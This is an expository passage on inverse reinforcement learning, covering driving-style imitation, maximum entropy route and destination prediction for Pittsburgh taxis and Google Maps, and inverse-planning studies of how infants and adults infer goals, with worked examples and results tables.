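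Abbeel and Ng compared their method with three forms of copying. The most literal one repeated the demonstrator's action in any square the demonstrator had visited, and otherwise moved at random. Because the grid has 16,384 squares, this program needed many demonstrations to find its way reliably. The other two applied one rule throughout each region, using either the most common action or the observed mixture of actions. They did better at first but never matched the demonstrator, because the right action can differ between squares in the same region. Abbeel and Ng's method came close to the demonstrator's performance after only a few demonstrations, and needed even fewer when they specified which regions carried rewards.

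The test conditions favoured inferring rewards in two ways. The true reward was exactly a weighted sum of the features given to the program that inferred it. That program could also compute optimal policies from a perfect model of the grid, which the copying programs did not use. Much of its advantage over them comes from the model rather than the demonstrations, though using such a model is reasonable where one exists.

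### Five ways to drive

In the driving simulator, the car travels along a three-lane highway at a constant 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour), faster than all the other cars. It can't brake, so it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a collision. It has five actions: steer into one of the three lanes, or drive on the grass to the left or right. Five of the 15 features record which of these positions the car is in, and the other ten record the distance to the nearest car in its lane, from seven car lengths in one direction to two in the other. A distance of zero means a collision. The simulator took ten samples a second, so two minutes of driving gave 1,200 samples per style.

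One of the two researchers drove all the demonstrations. The "nice" driver puts avoiding collisions first, then prefers lanes further to the right, and uses the grass only as a last resort. The "nasty" driver hits as many cars as possible. The "right lane nice" driver keeps to the right lane and swerves onto the grass to avoid cars, while the "right lane nasty" driver stays on the grass and returns to the road to hit them. The "middle lane" driver stays in the middle lane and ignores other cars, so it hits every car in that lane.

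After 30 rounds for each style, a person inspected the policies and selected one. Abbeel and Ng published some of that policy's feature expectations beside the demonstrator's, and the weights that produced the policy. The collision figures below are roughly the share of driving time spent in contact with another car.

| Style | Collisions, person | Collisions, program | Weight on collisions | Weight on middle lane | Weight on right lane |
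|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| Nasty | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.234 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| Right lane nice | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.106 | −0.039 | 0.093 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.108 | −0.067 | 0.059 |
| Middle lane | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.009 | 0.813 | −0.510 |

Most of the weights make sense. The weight on collisions is negative for the two nice styles and positive for the nasty ones. The drivers in the last two rows were both in contact with other cars 6% of the time, but for "right lane nasty" the weight on collisions is the largest that Abbeel and Ng printed, while for "middle lane" it is tiny compared with the weights on the lanes. The right-lane driver spent 71% of the time on the grass, where there were no cars to hit, but kept returning to the road. The middle-lane driver never changed lane, so a preference for the middle lane is enough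 to explain the crashes.

The numbers support few other conclusions. The car is always in exactly one of the five positions, so adding the same amount to all five position weights doesn't change how it should drive. The sign of a lane weight therefore means nothing by itself, and only the differences between lane weights matter. The collision weight may have the same problem, since it is one of ten distance weights and the published table omits the other nine. The rows also don't share a scale, so the middle-lane driver's 0.813 isn't evidence of an unusually strong lane preference.

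The program matched some styles less closely than others. The nasty demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and 47% in the right lane, while the program spent 32% and 58% and was in contact with other cars slightly more often. Abbeel and Ng had no true reward to score any of the styles against, and reported only that the program reproduced each one qualitatively.

Abbeel and Ng automated the trial and error that Obermayer and Muckler had complained about, but a person still selected the driving styles by eye, so the method depended partly on that person's judgement. This is acceptable for making a car drive nicely, but it is a serious weakness for an observer who wants to know what a stranger values, because the style attributed to the stranger then partly reflects the observer's idea of it.

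### When a weighted sum is not enough

Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008) soon applied the method to a real robotic car in *Apprenticeship Learning for Motion Planning with Application to Parking Lot Navigation*, using it to set the trade-offs in the car's path planner. The car learned "nice", "sloppy" and "backward" ways of crossing a parking lot from a few demonstrations of each.

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) exposed a limit of the method on a harder highway. Its two drivers could travel at up to four times the speed of traffic. The "lawful" driver does not speed in the right lane, and the "outlaw" speeds anywhere except near police cars. No weighted sum of a speed feature and a police feature can express the outlaw's rule, because it would give speeding the same bonus whether or not a police car was nearby. The program also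 received many features irrelevant to either rule.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm did little better than chance on this task. Its policy for the lawful driver chose the wrong action in 38.6% of cases, compared with 42.7% for a random policy, and its average speed was 1.05, compared with the demonstrator's 2.41. This does not necessarily contradict their theorem, which assumes suitable features and guarantees a match only for a blend of the policies in the collection or for the best one. Levine and colleagues' method, which builds new features by combining the given ones, reduced the error to 22.9%, with an average speed of 2.31.

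*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, a second paper by the same three researchers, replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that here assigns similar rewards to states with similar features while learning which features matter. The researchers compared rewards learned on one highway with the true reward, on that highway and on four new ones. With discrete features, the new method was modestly better than its rivals on the original highway and much better on the new ones. The older methods had found rewards that worked where they were learned, but for the wrong reasons, like the reward for pressing buttons in the two-room flat. The new method also coped with imperfect demonstrations by people. Levine and colleagues point out that they chose these tasks to be hard for weighted sums, and that simpler methods should do about as well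 when someone has already supplied the right features.

### Real drivers and real traffic

Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015), in *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration*, applied feature matching to real drivers. Some passengers enjoy hard acceleration while it makes others feel ill, so the researchers proposed that owners of self-driving cars show the car their preferred style by driving it themselves. The program fits a cost function to the recorded drive and uses it to plan later drives. The researchers reproduced different styles from real driving data.

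*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) still uses the basic approach. Its planner generates a set of candidate paths and treats the one closest to what the driver did as the driver's choice. Maximum entropy IRL, another way to match feature totals, then finds the weights that make these choices most probable. The weights are penalties and cannot be negative. That is sensible for a vehicle carrying a passenger, but it means the model cannot describe Abbeel and Ng's nasty driver, since it can represent a driver as indifferent to collisions but not as wanting them.

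Recordings of ordinary traffic come without style labels, and Koev (2026) warns in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* that a single reward fitted to a mixture of drivers typically collapses into an arbitrary average. In *HAD-Gen*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025) therefore sorted drivers before inferring rewards. They used two measures of risk: the time a car would need to cover the gap to the vehicle in front, and the closing speed divided by the gap. They classed drivers who spent much of their time at high risk as aggressive, and the others as normal or cautious. The researchers then inferred a reward for each group and used it to train simulated drivers, to provide realistic traffic for testing autonomous vehicles.

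In a generalisation test, 90.96% of these drivers reached their goal, 6.91% collided and 2.08% left the road. Wang and colleagues report that goal-reaching improved by over 20% on earlier approaches, but about one car in 14 still crashed, far more than in ordinary traffic. The failures could come from the rewards or from the policies trained on them. The researchers also partly created the three styles themselves, since the sorting rule defined "aggressive" before IRL began.

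A style may not be a fixed property of a driver. *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2023) studies how drivers weigh safety against progress, using a method related to IRL that treats traffic as a game between drivers. In one example, a driver wants to turn right while another car approaches and speeds up. Waiting scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, and turning scores −0.9 and 1. If the two weights add up to 1, the choice to wait shows only that the driver's weight on safety is at least 0.39.

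Even this figure depends on how the driver thinks. Sarkar and colleagues also considered an optimist who judges each action by its best possible outcome, whatever the other car does. For this driver, the same decision to wait implies a safety weight of at least 0.35. Across three datasets of real traffic, they found that the balance between safety and progress depended on the situation, so a driver who seems aggressive at a junction may be responding to the junction rather than showing a general driving style. Estimating the balance from data made models of driving considerably more accurate.

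### Styles on request

Abbeel and Ng's demonstrator acted out the driving styles, and more recent research on style also uses acted demonstrations. For *PersonaDrive* (2026), 15 people drove 55 simulated routes and were told to drive in a conservative, neutral or aggressive style. Their average speeds were 9.8, 13.2 and 17.5 miles per hour, respectively. The system imitates a style by retrieving suitable examples from these recordings, without inferring a reward. Acted styles make good test data because the researchers know what the drivers were supposed to be aiming for, but they are poor evidence of how aggressive drivers behave without such instructions.

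*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) obtained rewards for racing styles from people's preferences between drives rather than from demonstrations. The default reward put equal weights of 0.5 on overtaking and on avoiding collisions. For an aggressive style, the learned weight on overtaking rose to 2.7 and the collision penalty fell almost to zero. For a timid style, the penalty rose to 2.4. Unlike Abbeel and Ng's nasty driver, the aggressive racer was not rewarded for collisions.

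A driver may hang back because they dislike risk, which is part of their reward, or because they haven't looked far enough ahead to see a gap opening, which is not. Standard IRL cannot tell these apart because it assumes that everyone plans over the whole future. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, relaxed this assumption using recordings of 47 people driving on a simulated three-lane highway. The players scored more the faster they drove, and an episode ended when they crashed, ran out of fuel or had overtaken every car.

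Kim and colleagues trained four policies on one shared reward, represented by a neural network. Each policy explicitly added up rewards over a different period, from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds, and used its own learned estimate of the rewards after that. Another component learned how much weight to give each policy in each situation. On traffic scenarios not used in training, the combination predicted the drivers' next action correctly 71.8% of the time, compared with 62.9% for the standard method.

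A mixture of four policies can fit data more flexibly than a single policy, so some gain was expected, although the test on unseen traffic rules out mere memorising. The shared reward was consistent with the one the standard method had learned, so the predictions seem to have improved mainly because the model better described how people plan. In this experiment and a similar one on crossing a road, measures of inferred foresight also correlated with participants' self-reported anxiety and impulsiveness.

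## Predicting taxi routes and destinations, and routing in Google Maps

Abbeel and Ng's method finds a blend of policies that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations, but many blends match them equally well. Any of them will do if a car only has to drive as well as the demonstrator. Predicting a particular person's route is harder because it requires a probability for every route. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule for choosing those probabilities and tested it on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Google has since used a method derived from theirs to choose routes in Google Maps.

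### The least committed forecast

*Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), illustrates the ambiguity. If a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month, a model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and sending the driver in circles on that trip until both totals were reached.

Ziebart and colleagues ruled out such solutions with the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes had proposed in 1957. A distribution's entropy, −Σ P log P, is higher when its probability is spread more evenly. They chose the distribution over routes with the highest entropy among those that match the observed feature totals, because a less even one would favour some routes more than the totals justify.

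To find this distribution, one maximises the entropy with a Lagrange multiplier θ for each feature total that has to match. The solution makes log P(route) equal to θ·f(route) plus a constant, where f(route) is the list of the route's feature totals. Hence

P(route) = exp(θ·f(route)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all routes between the same two places. The multipliers act as reward weights. This is softmax choice applied to whole routes, with β fixed at 1, so large weights can mean either strong preferences or very consistent choices.

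Suppose a driver takes a 10-minute route on 80% of days and a 12-minute route on the rest, and time is the only feature. If each minute lowers a route's reward by c, the ratio of the two probabilities is exp(2c). The observed ratio is 4, so c = ln 4 / 2 = ln 2, or about 0.69 per minute. The expected time under the model is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.4 minutes, which equals the driver's observed average. Each extra minute halves a route's probability, so the model predicts that the driver would choose a 15-minute route over a 10-minute one once in 33 trips.

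### Fitting the weights

With more features there is usually no such shortcut, and a computer has to adjust the weights step by step. The average log probability of the recorded routes is

L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ)

where f̃ is the average of their feature totals. Differentiating log Z gives Σ P(route) f(route), the feature totals that the model expects. The gradient of L is therefore the observed totals minus the expected ones.

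In the example, a computer that starts with a time cost of zero gives each route a probability of 50%, so the expected time is 11 minutes. That is more than the observed 10.4, so the computer raises the cost. If it overshoots to 1 per minute, the expected time falls to 10.24 minutes and the computer lowers the cost again. When each action has only one possible outcome, L has no peaks below its maximum where this process could get stuck. At the maximum, the expected and observed totals match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies, and the model does as well as the demonstrator under any weights on those features.

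Computing the expected totals is the hard part, because the number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length. The algorithm in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* avoids listing them:

1. In the backward pass, give the destination a weight of 1 and work back through the network. The weight of a road is exp(−cost) times the weight of the junction it leads to. The weight of a junction is the sum of the weights of the roads leaving it.
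2. In the forward pass, do the same from the starting point, so that each junction also gets a weight for all the ways of reaching it.
3. For each road, multiply the forward weight at its beginning, exp(−cost), and the backward weight at its end, then divide by Z. The result is the expected number of times the driver uses that road.

Suppose the driver's two routes share their first 4 minutes and then fork into a 6-minute road and an 8-minute road. Each minute halves the weight, so the fork has a backward weight of 1/64 + 1/256 = 5/256 and a forward weight of 1/16. Z is the product of the two. The expected use of the 8-minute road is (1/16 × 1/256) / (1/16 × 5/256) = 1/5, as it should be. To get the expected totals, we multiply each road's expected use by its features and add up the results.

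### Whole routes or single turns?

Other researchers had applied softmax choice to each turn separately, scoring a turn by the best route that starts with it. This can rank whole routes wrongly. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which begin with the same road. At A, the driver faces two equally good options, so the turn-by-turn model gives the route with its own first road 50% and the other two 25% each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third.

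The turn-by-turn model can still favour the separate route when it is slightly slower than the others. Suppose the separate route takes 10.5 minutes, the other two take 10 minutes each, and each extra minute again halves the probability. The turn-by-turn model gives the slowest route 41% and the faster ones 29% each. The maximum entropy model gives the slowest route 26% and the others 37% each. It avoids the error because it scores each turn by all the routes that follow, not only by the best one.

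But counting routes can also mislead. If the two faster routes differ only in which side of a small square they pass, most drivers would regard them as one, and the turn-by-turn forecast may be closer to the truth. The other argument for the maximum entropy model is computational. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues point out in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* that the turn-by-turn likelihood can have several peaks, so an algorithm may settle on the wrong weights.

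### When outcomes are random

On a road map, actions have predictable results, since turning left always leads to the road on the left. When results are uncertain, the 2008 method weights each course of events by the probability of its random outcomes and assumes that this randomness has little effect on behaviour. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the resulting model can predict reckless behaviour, because a good enough outcome can outweigh the low probability of reaching it.

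Suppose a driver can take a road that always takes 12 minutes or a ferry that takes 4 minutes if the boat is waiting and 60 if it has just left, with equal chances. The ferry takes 32 minutes on average. The model halves a route's weight for each minute of travel, so the road has a weight of 2⁻¹², while catching the boat has a weight of ½ × 2⁻⁴ = 2⁻⁵, which is 128 times as large. The model therefore predicts that the driver will choose the ferry over 99% of the time, as if the driver could also choose whether the boat was waiting. If a driver sensibly avoided the ferry, an observer using this model might infer that the driver disliked boats.

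Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by maximising only the uncertainty about the driver's actions, given what the driver knows when taking each one. The solution is softmax choice with β = 1. Q(s, a) is still the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, but the value of a state becomes

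V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the available actions

The causal model averages over random outcomes before comparing actions. It scores the ferry at 32 minutes and gives it a probability of about one in a million. If nothing is random, the causal model gives the same probabilities as the original one. Ziebart and colleagues proved that the causal model has the best worst-case log score of any forecast that uses only the feature totals, the known dynamics and what has happened so far.

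The causal method was tested on five short simulated flights in which a noisy controller tried to keep a helicopter hovering. Another method, maximum margin planning, looks for cost weights that make the demonstrations better than any alternative. It produced a poor controller because no weights of the assumed form made those imperfect flights optimal. The causal method's controller did at least as well as the demonstrations when both were scored with the true cost function.

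The original entropy model can also be fitted more accurately than it was in 2008. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) proved that the published algorithm computes wrong feature expectations in some problems with random outcomes, and derived an exact version. With 50 demonstrations on a small grid of slippery ice, the exact version reduced the loss in value from 634 to 55. It doesn't change how the model itself handles random outcomes.

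### Twenty-five taxi drivers

For the Pittsburgh study, 25 Yellow Cab drivers carried GPS loggers for 12 weeks, recording over 100,000 miles in more than 3,000 hours of driving. Ziebart and colleagues matched the readings to a map with over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them, then split them into about 13,000 trips wherever a taxi had stopped for long enough. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too circular. They used a fifth of the remaining trips for training and the other 7,403 for testing.

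Each destination creates a slightly different MDP, in which the trip ends on arrival, but the researchers assumed that the same weights apply to every destination. Their 22 features were the miles of each road type, speed class and number of lanes, and the counts of each type of turn, from hard left to hard right. To save time during training, they compared each recorded route only with other reasonably good routes.

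Given a trip's start and destination, each method then predicted the route:

| Method | Distance shared with actual route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by estimated time | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Turn-by-turn softmax, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Turn-by-turn softmax, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
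| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum entropy model did best on every measure, by statistically significant margins. But it beat the best route under the turn-by-turn weights by only about one percentage point of distance, compared with more than six over the fastest route. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning the drivers' preferences, and less from the entropy principle. The principle made a bigger difference to the probabilities. If the logarithms are natural, the maximum entropy model gave a typical recorded route almost three times the probability that the turn-by-turn model did.

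*Navigate Like a Cabbie* added data on the time of day, day of the week, accidents, congestion and closures, and a separate cost for every road segment. It also used 80% of the trips for training. The shared distance rose to 82.6%, and 61.0% of predictions matched at least 90% of the route. At 55,725 junctions with a real choice, the model predicted 93.2% of next turns correctly, compared with 91.0% without the time and traffic data. The best model based only on counts of past turns reached 86.2%.

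The inferred weights describe the drivers less directly than these scores suggest. As with the lane weights in Abbeel and Ng's simulator, only some combinations of the weights are meaningful, because every mile belongs to exactly one road type, one speed class and one lane class. Both papers also fitted a single set of weights to all the drivers. If four drivers always took a 10-minute route and a fifth always took a 12-minute one, the model would infer the same 0.69 per minute as for one driver who took the 10-minute route four times out of five.

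People differ in the routes they prefer. When Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students about a familiar trip with seven possible routes, no route was the favourite of more than eight students under any conditions. Fifteen students changed their choice depending on conditions such as rush hour or snow. A taxi driver's route may reflect the passenger's instructions as well as the driver's own preferences.

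The 2008 algorithm did much worse in a later test on taxis in Porto, Portugal. Snoswell and colleagues used 19,359 trips on a network of 292,604 road segments. Their exact algorithm predicted routes better than a rule that always picked the shortest path, but the 2008 algorithm did far worse than that rule. Each turn in the Porto model always led to the same road segment, so random outcomes cannot explain the failure. Ziebart and colleagues had fixed the endpoints of each trip and limited training to good routes, which may be why their version worked much better in Pittsburgh.

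### Where is the taxi going?

A driver who heads west is probably not going to the airport in the east. The route model makes this inference exact through Bayes' theorem. If the driver has gone from A to B, then

P(destination | path from A to B) ∝ [Σ exp(θ·f) over routes from B to the destination] / [Σ exp(θ·f) over routes from A to the destination] × P(destination)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the destination before the trip began. The fraction measures how well the path so far fits a trip to that destination. The reward already collected between A and B is the same for every destination, so it cancels. The backward and forward passes compute both sums.

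Suppose a driver starts at A, 10 minutes from both X and Y, and after 5 minutes reaches B, which is 5 minutes from X and 9 from Y. Driving to Y via B would take 14 minutes, a detour of 4. If each extra minute halves a route's probability, and we count only the fastest route to each place, the path favours X by 2⁴, or 16 to 1. If drivers went to Y four times as often as to X, the odds would fall to 4 to 1. Psychologists have used the same kind of reasoning to model how people guess where someone is heading.

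In the first taxi paper, Ziebart and colleagues gave an example with five possible destinations. The taxi's westward path nearly ruled out three destinations in the east, but the model had to separate the other two mainly by their priors. The second paper set the harder task of naming a point on the map, without a known list of destinations. The researchers used 1,881 withheld trips and did not tell the model how much of each trip was over. The average errors, in kilometres, were:

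| Share of trip seen | Past-choice model, 20 × 20 grid | Predestination, 80 × 80 grid | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.69 | 8.69 | 6.70 |
| 20% | 8.99 | 7.27 | 5.81 |
| 40% | 8.23 | 5.28 | 5.01 |
| 60% | 7.66 | 4.46 | 4.70 |
| 80% | 6.94 | 3.95 | 3.98 |
| 90% | 6.40 | 3.69 | 3.32 |

Predestination, an earlier system by John Krumm and Eric Horvitz, also assumes that drivers take efficient routes, but it measures efficiency by travel time alone. Learning the drivers' own costs helped most early in the trip, when little of the route had been observed. By 60% of the way through, Predestination's predictions were slightly better.

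The maximum entropy figures use the probability-weighted average of the possible destinations, which may be a place where nobody would stop. Predicting the single most probable destination instead gave a much larger error 10% of the way through the trip (11.18 km) and a slightly smaller one at 90% (3.13 km). An error of over 3 km near the end of a trip is too large for many uses, but taxis go almost anywhere, and Ziebart and colleagues expected ordinary drivers, who visit fewer places, to be much easier to predict.

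### Two hundred million road segments

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied these ideas to a worldwide network with 200 million states. The main obstacle was planning, because each adjustment of the weights requires solving the route problem again for every trip in the batch, and the backward pass of the maximum entropy method spreads from the destination only one road segment at a time. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, adds that the network can't be divided into pieces smaller than a metropolitan area, because training has to consider all the reasonable alternatives to each route.

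A second difficulty is that softmax choice gives some probability even to routes that circle a block many times before arriving. These routes add little to the sum over all routes if the costs are high enough, but as the costs approach zero, the sum can become infinite. Barnes and colleagues saw training go wrong in this way.

Receding Horizon Inverse Planning models the driver's first H steps from each point on the recorded route as a softmax choice over many routes. It then assumes that the driver takes the best remaining route, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds with little computation. The method reduces to maximum margin planning when H = 0, to the turn-by-turn softmax when H = 1, and to the maximum entropy method when H has no limit. In experiments, H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy.

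Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, considering many nearby options and approximating the rest. The evidence is slight, since accuracy in that comparison varied by only about 0.2 percentage points.

They also made the problem smaller by dividing the world into regions, each with its own reward model, and by merging any road segment that had only one exit into the next. Merging segments and storing junctions more compactly made training 2.7 times faster with almost no effect on the routes. The program trained on 110 million routes from a fixed sample of trips over two weeks. Training the final model took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 1.4 years.

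The largest reward model had 360 million parameters, most of them separate adjustments for each link in the road network. The researchers compared it with Google's existing method, which used predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. A route counted as correct only if it matched the traveller's route exactly. In relative terms, the match rate rose by 15.9% for driving and by 24.1% for two-wheelers such as scooters and mopeds, though the two-wheeler figure came from a smaller set of cities. For driving worldwide, the rate rose from about 43% to about 50%.

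In nine test cities, the existing method matched 42.7% of driving routes, and maximum entropy IRL with a simple weighted sum matched 45.2%. Adding a parameter for each link gave the largest gain, raising the match rate to 49.2%, and adding a neural network raised it to 50.1%. Replacing maximum entropy with the receding-horizon method gave 50.3%. Barnes and colleagues call that last gain statistically significant, but their threshold was p < 0.122, much looser than the usual 0.05. Turn-by-turn softmax with the same reward model matched 49.9% of driving routes and beat maximum entropy for two-wheelers, by 55.5% to 54.9%. Its tendency to misrank routes did little harm here because Google used the inferred rewards to find the best route and did not need the probabilities.

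Some of the extra parameters corrected errors in the map. In Nottingham, England, Google's data marked a convenient road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was almost never closed. Google Maps sent drivers on a long detour, but many of them used the road anyway. IRL gave the gated segment a large positive reward. This compensated for Google's mistake and improves routing, but the reward is misleading as a measure of preference, since the drivers presumably had no special liking for the gate. Potential shaping can also change the rewards of individual links without changing the best routes, which is another reason not to interpret a single link's reward as a preference.

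The trips came from people using Google Maps navigation. Some of them were probably following its suggestions, so the data partly recorded the behaviour of the old routing system. Barnes and colleagues removed many poor routes from the data, but they acknowledge that the model would still learn some rewards that don't reflect what travellers want.

In deployment, Google computed the reward of every road link in advance and stored the results in a table. An ordinary graph search then found the highest-reward path for each request. The same table works for every destination, whereas a learned policy would need different turns for each one. Barnes reports that the model improved routes for users in live A/B experiments.

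### Route choice since then

Barnes and colleagues suggested personal preferences, walking and cycling as topics for future work. Researchers outside Google have continued to study route choice, and *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice (2026)* reviews IRL and imitation learning for both routes and daily activities. It cites a method by Zhang and colleagues (2024) for planning routes that suit a particular driver. Their method builds on recursive logit, a model from transport economics that gives the same route probabilities as maximum entropy IRL on an ordinary road network.

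*A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories (2026)* counts IRL and newer sequence models among the strong baselines for predicting routes. One example it gives is a method by Zhao and Liang (2023), whose learned reward depends on the trip's context. It notes that most learning-based methods still aim to learn route probabilities for a given start and destination, rules for choosing the next road, or hidden reward functions. The paper instead aims to reproduce individual drivers' routes, which a single set of weights shared by 25 taxi drivers could not do.

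## How people infer a goal from part of a path

The Pittsburgh taxi model forecast a destination by measuring how well the route so far fitted a trip to each place. People make similar guesses every day, often after seeing a stranger take only a few steps. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people reason in the same way: they assume that the stranger plans sensibly and work back to the goal. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning. They want to explain the observer's judgment, so Baker and colleagues scored their models by how closely the models reproduced human guesses, whether or not those guesses were correct.

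### What infants expect

Infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect. Researchers therefore show them one event until they lose interest, then measure how long they look at variations on it. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues used this method with infants who watched an agent jump over an obstacle to reach its goal. The researchers then removed the obstacle, and the agent either made the same jump again or went straight to the goal. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though it was the more familiar movement, which suggests that they expected the straight path. Infants who had seen the same jumps with the obstacle beyond the goal, where it gave no reason to jump, showed no such expectation.

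Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, pointed out that findings of this kind could have simpler explanations. Infants might know only that things move in straight lines when nothing is in the way. They might also learn during the experiment that this particular agent is efficient, or that its jumps match the barrier's height. Liu and Spelke ran three experiments, each with 20 six-month-olds, to distinguish between these possibilities.

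In the first, a barrier dropped between a smiling red ball and a blue cone, and the ball jumped over it to reach the cone. The barriers varied in height, and the ball always cleared them by the same margin. Then a much lower barrier appeared, and the ball either made a low jump suited to the barrier or repeated its highest earlier jump. Infants looked at the high jump for 16.2 seconds on average and at the low one for 11.4. Since both paths were curved, a rule about straight lines could not explain the difference.

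The second experiment used the same jumps but put every barrier beyond the cone. Looking times no longer differed reliably (11.2 seconds for high jumps and 12.8 for low ones), so infants don't simply prefer to watch high or fast jumps. In the third experiment, the ball first jumped for no reason and then met a low barrier for the first time. These infants could not have learned that the ball was efficient, yet they still looked longer at the needlessly high jump (12.5 seconds versus 10.2).

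The samples were small. The contrast between the first two experiments is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.042), but leaving out one unusual infant raises p to 0.081. Liu and Spelke also acknowledge that the infants may have responded only to the length or directness of the path, without any idea of effort.

An observer can expect efficient movement without having an idea of other minds. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) gives two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by its result, while "It wanted to be on the other side" attributes a wish to the chicken. The paper argues that infants begin with explanations by result and only later extend them to include wishes and beliefs. Baker and colleagues built their models on the simpler, result-based scheme. The models contain an environment, a goal and an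 action, and the agent always knows the whole maze.

### Working back through a plan

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) had already used the framework to give a qualitative account of the infant findings. For a quantitative test they needed adults, who can say how likely they think each goal is. Their agent was a dot moving on a grid. A step up, down or sideways costs 1, a diagonal step costs √2, and standing still costs 1, until the agent reaches its goal and the costs stop. The agent chooses by softmax, so it usually takes a short route but sometimes strays. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each goal:

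P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

Suppose a wall with a gap in it separates an agent from two possible goals, A and B. Reaching B costs 8 through the gap and 11 around the wall. Reaching A costs 10 either way. An observer who thinks both goals equally likely sees the agent go around. With β = 1,

P(around | A) = 0.5

P(around | B) = exp(−11) / (exp(−8) + exp(−11)) ≈ 0.047

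P(A | around) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.047) ≈ 0.91

If β is 0.5, an agent heading for B would go around the wall about 18% of the time, and the probability of A falls to about 73%. If the wall has no gap, the agent must go around it whatever its goal, and the probability of A is only 50%. Walking around the wall is evidence for A only when the agent could have taken a shorter way to B.

Baker and colleagues compared four models, which differ in the kinds of goal they allow:

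- M1 assumes one fixed goal. It can explain a detour only as noise.
- M2 allows the agent to change its goal after any move, with probability γ. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor.)
- M3 allows the agent to visit a subgoal on the way to its final goal, with prior probability κ.
- H, a heuristic, looks only at the latest move and assumes that the agent is heading for whatever it just moved towards.

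Suppose the agent has gone around the wall and now steps towards B, which it would do 90% of the time if its goal were B and 10% of the time if its goal were A. In M1, the whole earlier path still counts, so A remains slightly more likely, at 54%. In M2, the earlier path counts for less. If there was a 25% chance that the agent picked a new goal just before this step, with A and B equally likely, the probability of B is 68%. H leaves out the wall, and the probability of B is 90%.

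### Three tests in a maze

In the first experiment, 16 volunteers from MIT's pool watched animations of "aliens" moving around a grid 17 squares wide and nine high. The letters A, B and C marked the possible goals. Each animation paused partway, and the viewer picked the most likely goal and rated the others against it on a nine-point scale. The 99 stimuli varied the path, the position of C and whether the wall had a gap.

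The second experiment, again with 16 people, used the same paths. Viewers saw a longer stretch of a path and then judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. Baker and colleagues had reported an earlier version of both tasks in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*.

In the third experiment, 23 people watched an alien travel to a visible goal, then predicted which of two paths it would take from a new starting point, one straight to the goal and the other through a possible subgoal. Each alien made four such journeys, and participants updated their prediction after each one.

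The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. Baker and colleagues calculated the correlations using a method that guards against favouring a model just because it has more adjustable parameters.

| Task | M1 | M2 | M3 | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the present goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judge an earlier goal in retrospect | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
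| Predict a new path | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

In the first task, the models disagreed mainly when the agent had just passed a wall with a gap and its latest moves fitted goals A and B equally well. People who had seen it go around the wall rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while model H rated them about equally likely. When the agent then turned towards B, people, M2 and H all came to favour B, but M1 still favoured A.

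M1 and M3 could not have done well in the second task, because in both models one goal, with or without a subgoal, governs the whole path. The goal they infer is therefore the same for every point along the path, whereas people gave different answers for different points. People also seemed to assume a less reliable agent than in the first experiment, since M2 now fitted best with β = 0.5 instead of 2. The instructions may have encouraged this by telling viewers that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go.

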